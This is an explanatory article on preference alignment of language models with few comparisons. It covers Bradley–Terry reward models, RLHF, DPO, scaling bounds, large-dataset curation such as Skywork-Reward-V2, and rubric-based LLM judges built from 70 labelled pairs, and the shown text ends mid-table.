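# Aligning language models from few preference comparisons: methods, evidence and comparison with large-scale reward-model training

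## What preference alignment is, and why few comparisons are hard to learn from

Preference alignment means training a language model on people's choices between answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Pre-training on large amounts of text teaches it which continuations are likely, but not which of several likely answers a person would prefer. In *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) define preference learning as a procedure that turns one language model into another whose answers rank higher under human preferences. They treat it as part of alignment, the wider problem of making a system behave as people want.

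Developers usually collect tens of thousands of these choices or more. Some researchers try to align models with far fewer, from a handful per person to about 3,000 in total. This is hard because of the way the standard methods learn.

### The preference pair and the Bradley–Terry model

The unit of data is the preference pair, or comparison, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the answer that someone preferred. Suppose a tenant asks for a message to the landlord about a broken heater. Answer A has five formal sentences, gives the date of the failure and asks for a repair by Friday. Answer B has two friendly lines about how cold the flat is. The tenant picks A. The label shows this choice but not the reason for it. The tenant may have liked the formal tone, the date or the deadline, or may have wanted a longer message.

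To learn from such labels, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score and ties the chance of a preference to the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, the sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. The formula allows for people who choose inconsistently, as long as they do so less often when the answers are far apart in score.

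The model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer using only the difference between their scores. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one prompt whose answers score 101 and 100 and another whose answers score 1 and 0. In both pairs, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being preferred, even though the rejected answer in the first pair scores far higher than the preferred answer in the second. Such scores rank answers to the same prompt but are little help in comparing answers to different prompts. Human preferences are also not always transitive, as *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) points out. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

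### Reward models and RLHF

A reward model is a model that learns the score $r$ from preference pairs. Developers often build it from the language model itself, by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the scores until the preferred answer scores higher in as many pairs as possible.

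Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in two stages. The first stage fits it to the comparisons. In the second, the language model, which this literature calls the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Before both stages comes a round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, count that round as a phase of its own. The second stage maximizes

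$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty.

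A reward model is accurate on answers like those it learned from, and Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to such answers. The penalty also preserves some variety in the answers. The procedure still depends on the first stage, which trains the reward model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect what the policy learns, and a reward model fitted to very few pairs is likely to be poor.

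### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective above, which has an exact solution. For a given reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also run in the other direction and express the reward through the policy:

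$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of two rewards, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the policy, the reference model and the pairs. Let $d(x,y)$ be the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model to the policy:

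$$d(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(x,y_w) - d(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it;
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one;
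- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts;
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, which stays fixed;
- $\beta$ is the same price as before: the larger it is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model;
- $\sigma$ is the logistic curve.

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $d$ is zero for both answers and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the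 model can degenerate. The penalty for drifting remains and enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

DPO removes the need for a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning loop, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of labels needed, because it uses the same preference pairs and the same Bradley–Terry assumption as RLHF. In the landlord example, the loss falls whether the policy learns to write formally, set deadlines or write at length.

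### Entropy and perplexity

The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities. Those same token probabilities yield two measures of how sure a model is of what it writes, and both recur in work on small datasets. Token entropy, which Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, turn into a reward, describes how widely the probability is spread at step $t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P_t(v)\log P_t(v)$$

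The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, and low entropy means high confidence. In a vocabulary of four tokens, for example, if one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 (with natural logarithms). If all four have 0.25, it is 1.39, the highest value possible for four tokens.

Perplexity, which Zhao and colleagues use in GFRIEND, looks back over a finished text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_T$ and considers only the tokens that are actually in it:

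$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 have a perplexity of 1.41. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 have a perplexity of 4.64, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four or five equally likely tokens. Neither formula uses human judgements, so a model can compute both on unlabelled text, which makes them attractive when labels are scarce. Experiments are needed to show whether either is related to preference.

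### What counts as few, and who has only a few

"Few-shot" has no fixed meaning in this literature. The numbers it refers to differ by a factor of several hundred, and they do not all count the same thing.

In personalization, where the aim is to fit a model to one user, the number of comparisons includes only that user's. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) asks a new user 10 to 20 questions, and reports that five answers are enough for its reward model to beat a standard one on simulated users. The method also relies on a larger set of labels from other people. Other papers' figures are totals. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives written criteria for judging answers, and its procedure settles after 70 pairs in total. GFRIEND and GEM train on 3,000, which is few only compared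 with the 100,000 or more that *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) lists as the requirement for RLHF.

| Work | Preference pairs | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 5 to 20 | Answers from one new user |
| Xu and colleagues | 12 | Labels from one new user, in a test on the chatbot comparisons of Chatbot Arena |
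| Xie and colleagues | 70 | All pairs behind one set of written criteria |
| Zhao and colleagues, GFRIEND | 3,000 | All pairs in the general training set of a reward model |
| Zhao and colleagues, GEM | 3,000 | All pairs in the general training set of a policy |

The need to learn from few comparisons is clearest in specialist fields. In medicine or law, a useful label comes from someone qualified to tell a sound answer from one that only seems plausible, and such people are expensive. Szep and colleagues add chemistry, finance and languages with little written material to the list.

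A single user has the patience to label only a few comparisons, because each one requires reading two answers. Xu and colleagues observe that even familiar users leave only short histories. Pooling everyone's labels provides more data but averages out differences between users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user prefers the formal answer and another the casual one, a shared reward model gives both answers about the same score and satisfies neither user. Training a separate model for each user avoids this, but Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that it typically takes thousands of labels per person. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) expect a model trained on only a few labels to overfit, reproducing the examples it has seen and failing on new ones.

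Small groups, such as a clinic or an editorial office, are in much the same position. They can produce more labels than one person, but their house style may differ from what the general public prefers, so public datasets are an imperfect substitute for their own labels.

### Why twenty comparisons mislead

A short calculation shows where the overfitting comes from. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, for instance which of the two answers contains more commas. In any one pair it points to the preferred answer with a probability of one half, like a coin. Over 20 independent pairs, the probability that it agrees with at least 16 of the labels is

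$$\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{6{,}196}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.006$$

That chance is small for commas alone, but answers differ in many ways, and about 6 of every 1,000 irrelevant features will match the labels this well by luck. Each will look like a good explanation of what the person wants. Including features that disagree with the labels just as consistently doubles the count, since a preference for "fewer commas" would explain such labels equally well.

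More labels remove the problem quickly, if the required agreement stays at 80%:

| Comparisons | Labels matched (at least) | Probability by chance | Expected among 1,000 irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.19 | 188 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.055 | 55 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.006 | 6 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.0000000006 | practically none |

Features that do matter can be hard to detect. Suppose the tenant does care about formality, and the more formal answer wins three times out of four. Over 20 comparisons, formality has only a 41% chance of reaching 16 agreements, the threshold that six irrelevant features reached.

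A reward model has even more freedom than a search through single features. Xu and colleagues represent each answer by 4,096 numbers taken from a language model. If the score were a freely weighted sum of those numbers, it could fit any 20 labels perfectly, even random ones, as long as the differences between the answers in the 20 pairs were linearly independent. A perfect fit to the training pairs would then be no evidence that the model had learned the user's preferences. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting how much of the score can vary from user to user.

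With 3,000 pairs, an irrelevant feature has only about 2 chances in 100 million of agreeing with at least 55% of the labels, so simple coincidences are no longer a problem. But a large network can still memorize the pairs, and there are many subjects that 3,000 prompts don't cover.

The calculation treats all 1,000 features as equally plausible, but a person reading the tenant's choices would suspect formality long before commas, because they know what people generally care about in a letter. The 20 labels don't contain that knowledge, so a method that works with so few has to get it from another source.

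The other option is to get more information from each label. One choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, so telling 1,000 candidate explanations apart takes at least ten choices, and more when people are inconsistent. Ten are enough only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half. Randomly drawn pairs seldom do that, because the two answers often differ in several ways at once or hardly differ at all.

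A few-shot method must therefore bring in information from elsewhere or choose its questions well. Researchers have tried five ways of doing so:

- They turn the labels into explicit criteria, written as a rubric (a list of points to check), and a language model that acts as judge applies the list to new answers.
- They have the model write its own judgements of each labelled pair, with reasons, and train on the many comparisons that result.
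- They use the entropy of the model's output as a reward, on the assumption that the pattern of its confidence marks the better answers.
- They learn from other people's preferences first, so that a new user's few labels only have to locate that user among patterns already found.
- They choose the questions, and ask for the comparison whose outcome the current estimate leaves most uncertain.

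## The case for large preference datasets

Each preference label contains little information, so most developers collect more labels. The main argument for doing so is breadth. People ask chatbots about tax returns, wedding speeches, Python errors and bereavement, and a good answer to one has little in common with a good answer to another. People also disagree. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collects ratings from 1,500 English speakers of varied backgrounds and countries, focusing on value-laden subjects such as immigration, abortion and euthanasia. A dataset from a few like-minded labellers would miss most of that disagreement.

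Rare topics require even more comparisons. If one prompt in 10,000 asks whether two medicines are safe together, a random sample of 3,000 comparisons has a 74% chance of containing no such prompt, while a sample of a million would contain about 100. A developer with a small budget would have to know in advance that the topic matters and deliberately collect comparisons on it.

The strength of this argument depends on how much labels on one topic help with another. A small dataset can be enough to identify what people want if they want the same few qualities everywhere, but only broad data will cover standards that differ by topic.

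### From hundreds of comparisons to millions

The field began with small datasets. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's comparisons between pairs of one- to two-second video clips. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. The Atari players used 5,500 comparisons per game, with more mixed results. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 and the computing $25, so they saw little benefit in reducing the number of comparisons further.

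In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their labellers picked the best of four texts, so each choice gave three preference pairs. For style, 5,000 choices were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for positive tone and 86% for vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices barely improved the results. Labellers preferred that model to the one trained on 5,000 in only 52% of cases for tone and 53% for description.

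The summarization models were trained on up to 60,000 human choices, but more data didn't always produce summaries that people preferred. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases but lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60%. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that noise explains this. They were more worried that the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers may have looked for it as a quick test of accuracy. More labels from the same people would have done little to correct that.

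Datasets grew as developers moved from single tasks to general assistants. OpenAI's next project on summaries (Stiennon et al., 2020) still used tens of thousands of comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, labellers ranked several answers to each prompt. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how training then split each ranking of $K$ answers into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but all 36 come from one person's reading of one prompt. By 2023, Meta had collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2.

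### The square-root bound

Zhu and colleagues also give a statistical reason for wanting so many. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the prompt and answer:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

The features $\phi_j$ are known, and the weights $\theta_j$ are what the labels have to reveal. In the landlord example, the features might be formality, length, friendliness, a date and a deadline. Fitting the weights to $n$ comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model leaves an error of roughly

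$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i\big)^2}\;\lesssim\; C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the true difference in score between the two answers of pair $i$, $\hat\Delta_i$ is the estimated difference, and $C$ is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the estimated difference. The right side has the same form as the error in an opinion poll, where halving the error takes four times as many respondents. Here the $n$ comparisons are spread over $d$ weights, which leaves $n/d$ comparisons for each.

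With $C$ set to 1, and without a small term for the level of confidence, the bound gives these values:

| Comparisons | Error with $d = 5$ | Error with $d = 4{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 60,000 | 0.009 | 0.26 |
| 400,000 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

With five weights, 20 comparisons are enough for a rough estimate of the difference in score between two answers, with an error of 0.5 points. If one answer leads by one point, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and an error of that size changes the estimate to 62% or 82%. With 4,000 weights, about one for each number in Xu and colleagues' representation of an answer, the same 20 comparisons leave an error of 14 points, which is larger than almost any real difference in score. Even 3,000 comparisons leave an error of more than one point. Reducing the error to 0.1 points takes 500 comparisons with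 five weights and 400,000 with 4,000 weights.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, for some problems of this kind, every method produces a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. A better way of fitting the weights therefore can't remove this gap, but having fewer weights to learn (a smaller $d$) would help.

The bound rests on assumptions that real reward models meet only in part:

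- The reward is linear in features that stay fixed. In practice, training usually changes the features too.
- People choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.
- Features and weights have a maximum size, and $C$ grows quickly with the product of the two maxima. Raising that product from 1 to 3 makes the bound 4.4 times as large, which takes 19 times as many comparisons to offset.
- The error covers only differences that occur in the data. If the two answers in every pair are equally formal, the estimated weight on formality can be wildly wrong without adding to it.

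The last point matters most for the argument about breadth. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated score stays at least 0.1 points short of the best on average, however many comparisons it has. The policy misjudges answers that rarely appear in the data. Lowering the scores of such answers makes the shortfall shrink as comparisons accumulate. A large dataset with gaps can therefore do worse than its size suggests.

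The figure of 4,000 may also be too pessimistic. If people's preferences vary along a few dozen directions, the effective $d$ is a few dozen, and the large datasets partly make up for not knowing which directions those are.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 26 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the large-data approach further than any earlier public work. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Most of the work went into deciding which existing labels to trust, and few of the labels are new human judgements.

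The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran in eight rounds:

1. A language model describes each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want, and how to judge this particular case.
2. Human annotators check a portion of the pairs against a strict protocol. They may use search engines, run code and consult language models, but the final verdict has to be their own.
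3. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models, and the human-checked pairs show where it goes wrong.
4. For each human-checked pair that the reward model gets wrong, the system fetches up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If the model is right with 60% confidence, it fetches up to four, and at 90% only one.
5. Several language models label the new pairs by vote, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt.

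The second stage used no human annotators and covered the remaining pairs, none of which originally had human labels. A pair stayed in the dataset if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label; otherwise, language models judged it again. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it as a further filter. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labelling.

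The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks in July 2025, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the gain. In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding curated pairs kept raising the score, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the model that Liu and colleagues had started from. Training on 1.8% of that version, about 290,000 pairs, was enough to outperform the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. However, those pairs had already been through the whole curation process, so the result doesn't mean that 290,000 raw labels would be enough.

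Liu and colleagues also varied how the human annotators worked, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the written description of the pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the answers, as in much ordinary preference labelling, added 0.4 points, while the full protocol added 3.2. In a separate test, filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1, which may be chance. These figures come from a single round, but they suggest that a small budget is better spent on careful labels than on many quick ones.

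### What more data buys

Whether it pays to go from thousands of comparisons to hundreds of thousands is a question that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address directly. Their theory starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. A policy that learns from them can at best pick the finest of those answers, and the best of a larger group is only slightly better. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 answers lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above it. The improvement over the original policy therefore has a ceiling:

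$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ is the maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed between the policy and the reference model. If $K$ is large enough, the gain grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of all others, so a label on one answer gives no information about another. Reward models rely on labels carrying over between answers, so the formula needed testing. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each smaller model, they recorded the highest true reward reached by selecting answers on its score, since selecting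 too hard on an imperfect score eventually lowers quality. For the smallest model, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in that peak. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%.

On the fitted curve, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 3,000 gives a reward model 29% of the improvement it would get from increasing it to 300,000. Increasing it to 30,000 gives 67%. Each additional comparison helps less, but much of the improvement still comes after 3,000.

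The experiment probably underestimates how well small datasets can perform. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their 3,000 comparisons cover only ten prompts. A developer with 3,000 labels would normally spread them over far more prompts.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found evidence that training on more questions improves a reward model. They trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 maths questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. Five solutions to every question and 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions both come to about 55,000 examples. Among datasets of equal size, those with more questions consistently produced better reward models, and performance rose almost linearly as questions were added. The result may not hold for matters of taste, because maths answers are either right or wrong.

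Hou and colleagues found limited returns in policy training, for which they collected more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept climbing, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks rose quickly and then levelled off. They recommend as much varied data as possible for the reward model and a moderate number of good prompts for the policy. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected training prompts in use rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. Neither result is evidence against collecting more preference labels, because the prompts in policy training have no human labels.

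*WorldPM* (2025) poses a more serious difficulty for the large-data view. The project trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. The models became steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as data and model size grew, and the larger ones improved on questions with definite answers. There was no such trend on subjective preferences, where the argument from human variety should apply most strongly and which matter most to a single user or a small group. Training on the forum data first still helped models that were then trained on smaller preference datasets, including one of only 7,000 examples.

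## Breaking a preference into explicit criteria and several scores

A reward model that learns only from comparisons must learn both what a formal letter looks like and whether the user wants one. A capable language model can already recognize a formal letter, an unsupported claim or an ignored instruction. On this view, comparisons only need to show which of these features matter and how much.

By the square-root bound, this could require far fewer labels, because five named qualities have far fewer weights to learn than thousands of unnamed features. This works only if the five qualities cover what people care about and the model scores them correctly.

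Some researchers write the qualities down as a rubric and let a language model weigh them. Others give each answer several numerical scores and combine them with a formula.

### Writing a rubric from 70 pairs

Xie and colleagues write a rubric without training any model. They use Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, which works on one labelled pair at a time:

1. The model compares the two answers and proposes criteria that would explain why the labelled answer won.
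2. It judges the same pair by those criteria, and the system checks whether the verdict matches the label.
3. If the verdict is wrong, the model rewrites the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

For the two letters to the landlord, the first draft of a criterion might be "prefer the friendlier letter". The model then picks letter B, but the label is A. With a second draft, "prefer the letter that states when the fault began and asks for a repair by a certain day", the model picks A, so the draft passes.

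On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons, the first drafts led to the labelled answer in 86.1% of pairs, and the share rose to 95.8% after nine rounds. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, the share rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 labels more consistently than people do.

The test is lenient because the model checks each criterion only against the pair it came from. If each draft had an even chance of pointing to the labelled answer, at least one of ten independent drafts would pass 99.9% of the time. A criterion can therefore pass even if it is based on the wrong reason, such as the deadline when the tenant cared about the tone.

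Criteria from different pairs also overlap, so the next step picks a varied subset. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector whose direction reflects its meaning. The method then looks for the set $R$ with the highest coding rate:

$$C(E_R,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}\,E_R^{\top}E_R\right)$$

The columns of $E_R$ are the vectors of the chosen criteria, $|R|$ is their number, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$, here 0.5, is the error allowed in describing the vectors. The entries of $E_R^{\top}E_R$ are the similarities between the criteria. The determinant grows with the volume that the vectors span, so the rate is higher when the criteria overlap less in meaning.

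If all the vectors have length one, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Adding a second criterion with an unrelated meaning raises the rate to 1.10, adding one with a similarity of 0.8 to the first raises it to 0.93, and adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. Once the set holds two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria. A drop in the rate is therefore also a sign to stop adding criteria.

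The method adds whichever criterion raises the rate most, since trying every possible subset would take too long, and repeats this until the next gain falls below 0.002. It processes the labelled pairs in batches of ten and updates the set after each batch. On HelpSteer3, the sixth batch brought a negative gain, and the procedure stopped after the seventh, with 70 pairs and about 60 criteria.

The coding rate does not depend on the labels. Adding a criterion unlike the others raises it, whether or not people care about that criterion, so only the earlier check on a single pair can filter out irrelevant ones. The figure of 70 is where new pairs stopped producing criteria with new meanings, but accuracy may stop improving with more labels at a different point.

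In the last step, the method arranges the criteria under five headings:

- factual accuracy and consistency with the context
- strict compliance with the user's requirements
- clarity and structure
- complete and coherent coverage
- fidelity to the narrative and context

The rubric lists concrete checks under each heading. One check under requirements, for example, is whether the answer exactly follows limits on format, length and number of items. An LLM judge reads the rubric together with the prompt and the two answers. Because the rubric has no numerical weights, the judge has to decide how to trade clarity against completeness. The 70 labels therefore help determine which criteria count, but not how much each one counts.

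### What the 70 pairs add

Xie and colleagues tested the rubric mainly on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives preference accuracy in percent for six judges. The hand-written prompt comes from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and uses no labels.

| Judge | No rubric | Five labelled examples | Hand-written prompt | Inverse Constitutional AI | Rubric from 70 pairs |
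|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.3 | 74.9 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6 | 75.2 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 73.1 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.7 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 86.9 |

The rubric raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.54 points, from 74.37% without any labels to 80.91%. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same base scored 78.20%. The hand-written prompt alone raised Qwen3-8B's score to 78.93%, so the 70 pairs added about two points over a carefully worded instruction. With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the instruction did better than the rubric.

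The rubric looks stronger across the four benchmarks Xie and colleagues used. The average score rose by 1.6 to 4.0 points, depending on the judge, and was higher than with the hand-written prompt for all six judges. The one clear failure was on RM-Bench, one of the four benchmarks, where Qwen3-14B's score fell from 87.7% to 83.2%.

The gains were uneven across subjects. On RewardBench 2, the rubric raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 10 points on safety and 9 on factual questions, but by only half a point on maths. A written criterion can lead a judge to check a calculation, but it doesn't improve the judge's arithmetic. The largest gain, 25 points, was on a set of ambiguous cases.

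Placing labelled examples in the judge's prompt is the simplest way to use a few preferences, but the judge still has to infer from each example what the labeller valued. Adding five examples lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 for five of the six judges. The comparison with the rubric is unequal, however, because the rubric drew on 14 times as many pairs.

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a closer rival. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by principles that developers have written. The inverse method starts from labelled preferences and infers principles that would explain them. Xie and colleagues object that it often leaves those principles unchecked and ends with scattered rules. Even so, it beat their rubric on RewardBench 2 with three of the six judges, although the rubric had the higher average over four benchmarks with five of the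 six. The evidence for writing criteria down is stronger than the evidence for Xie and colleagues' way of selecting them.

Tests with parts of the method removed point the same way. They use Qwen3-32B as the judge:

| Version of the rubric | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| Criteria written once, with no check or revision | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| Criteria revised without a check against the label | 82.0 | 85.8 |
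| Random choice from the pool of criteria | 79.1 | 86.8 |
| Full selection, but in one flat list | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| Full method | 82.3 | 88.1 |

Randomly chosen criteria produced more than half of the gain on RewardBench 2. Checking drafts against the label added only 0.3 points there but 2.3 on RM-Bench.

Scores on RewardBench 2 varied little between samples of pairs: the standard deviation across five runs on different samples was about 0.4 points. Rubrics from human labels and from GPT-4's labels also performed similarly, with averages within 1.2 points of each other for each of the three judges Xie and colleagues compared. They conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences and that 70 pairs are enough to find it. Another explanation is that the pairs mainly prompt Qwen3-32B to write down criteria it had already learned. Repeating the procedure with randomly swapped labels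 would help distinguish these explanations. If the resulting rubric worked nearly as well, the labels would have contributed little.

The rubric helped a weak judge only slightly, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score on RewardBench 2 from 43.8% to 45.4%. This fits the premise that comparisons select among criteria the model can already apply.

Xie and colleagues also used the rubric to train a policy. The judge labelled answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from those labels through DPO. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 51.3% to 54.2%, or from 42.8% to 57.0% after a style adjustment that removes the advantage of length and formatting. Labels from a Skywork reward model gave a higher raw win rate, 55.1%, but only 50.3% after the adjustment. The rubric's emphasis on concise answers may explain the difference. The comparison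 figures all come from another paper, including the 44.4% for labels from an AI judge without this rubric, so some of the gain may be due to a better judge rather than the rubric.

### Two users, two rankings

Numerical scores allow the weights to differ from person to person. Suppose a judge scores the two letters to the landlord from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

| | Completeness | Warmth | Brevity |
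|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A, with the dates and a deadline | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Letter B, two friendly lines | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| First user's weights | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second user's weights | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

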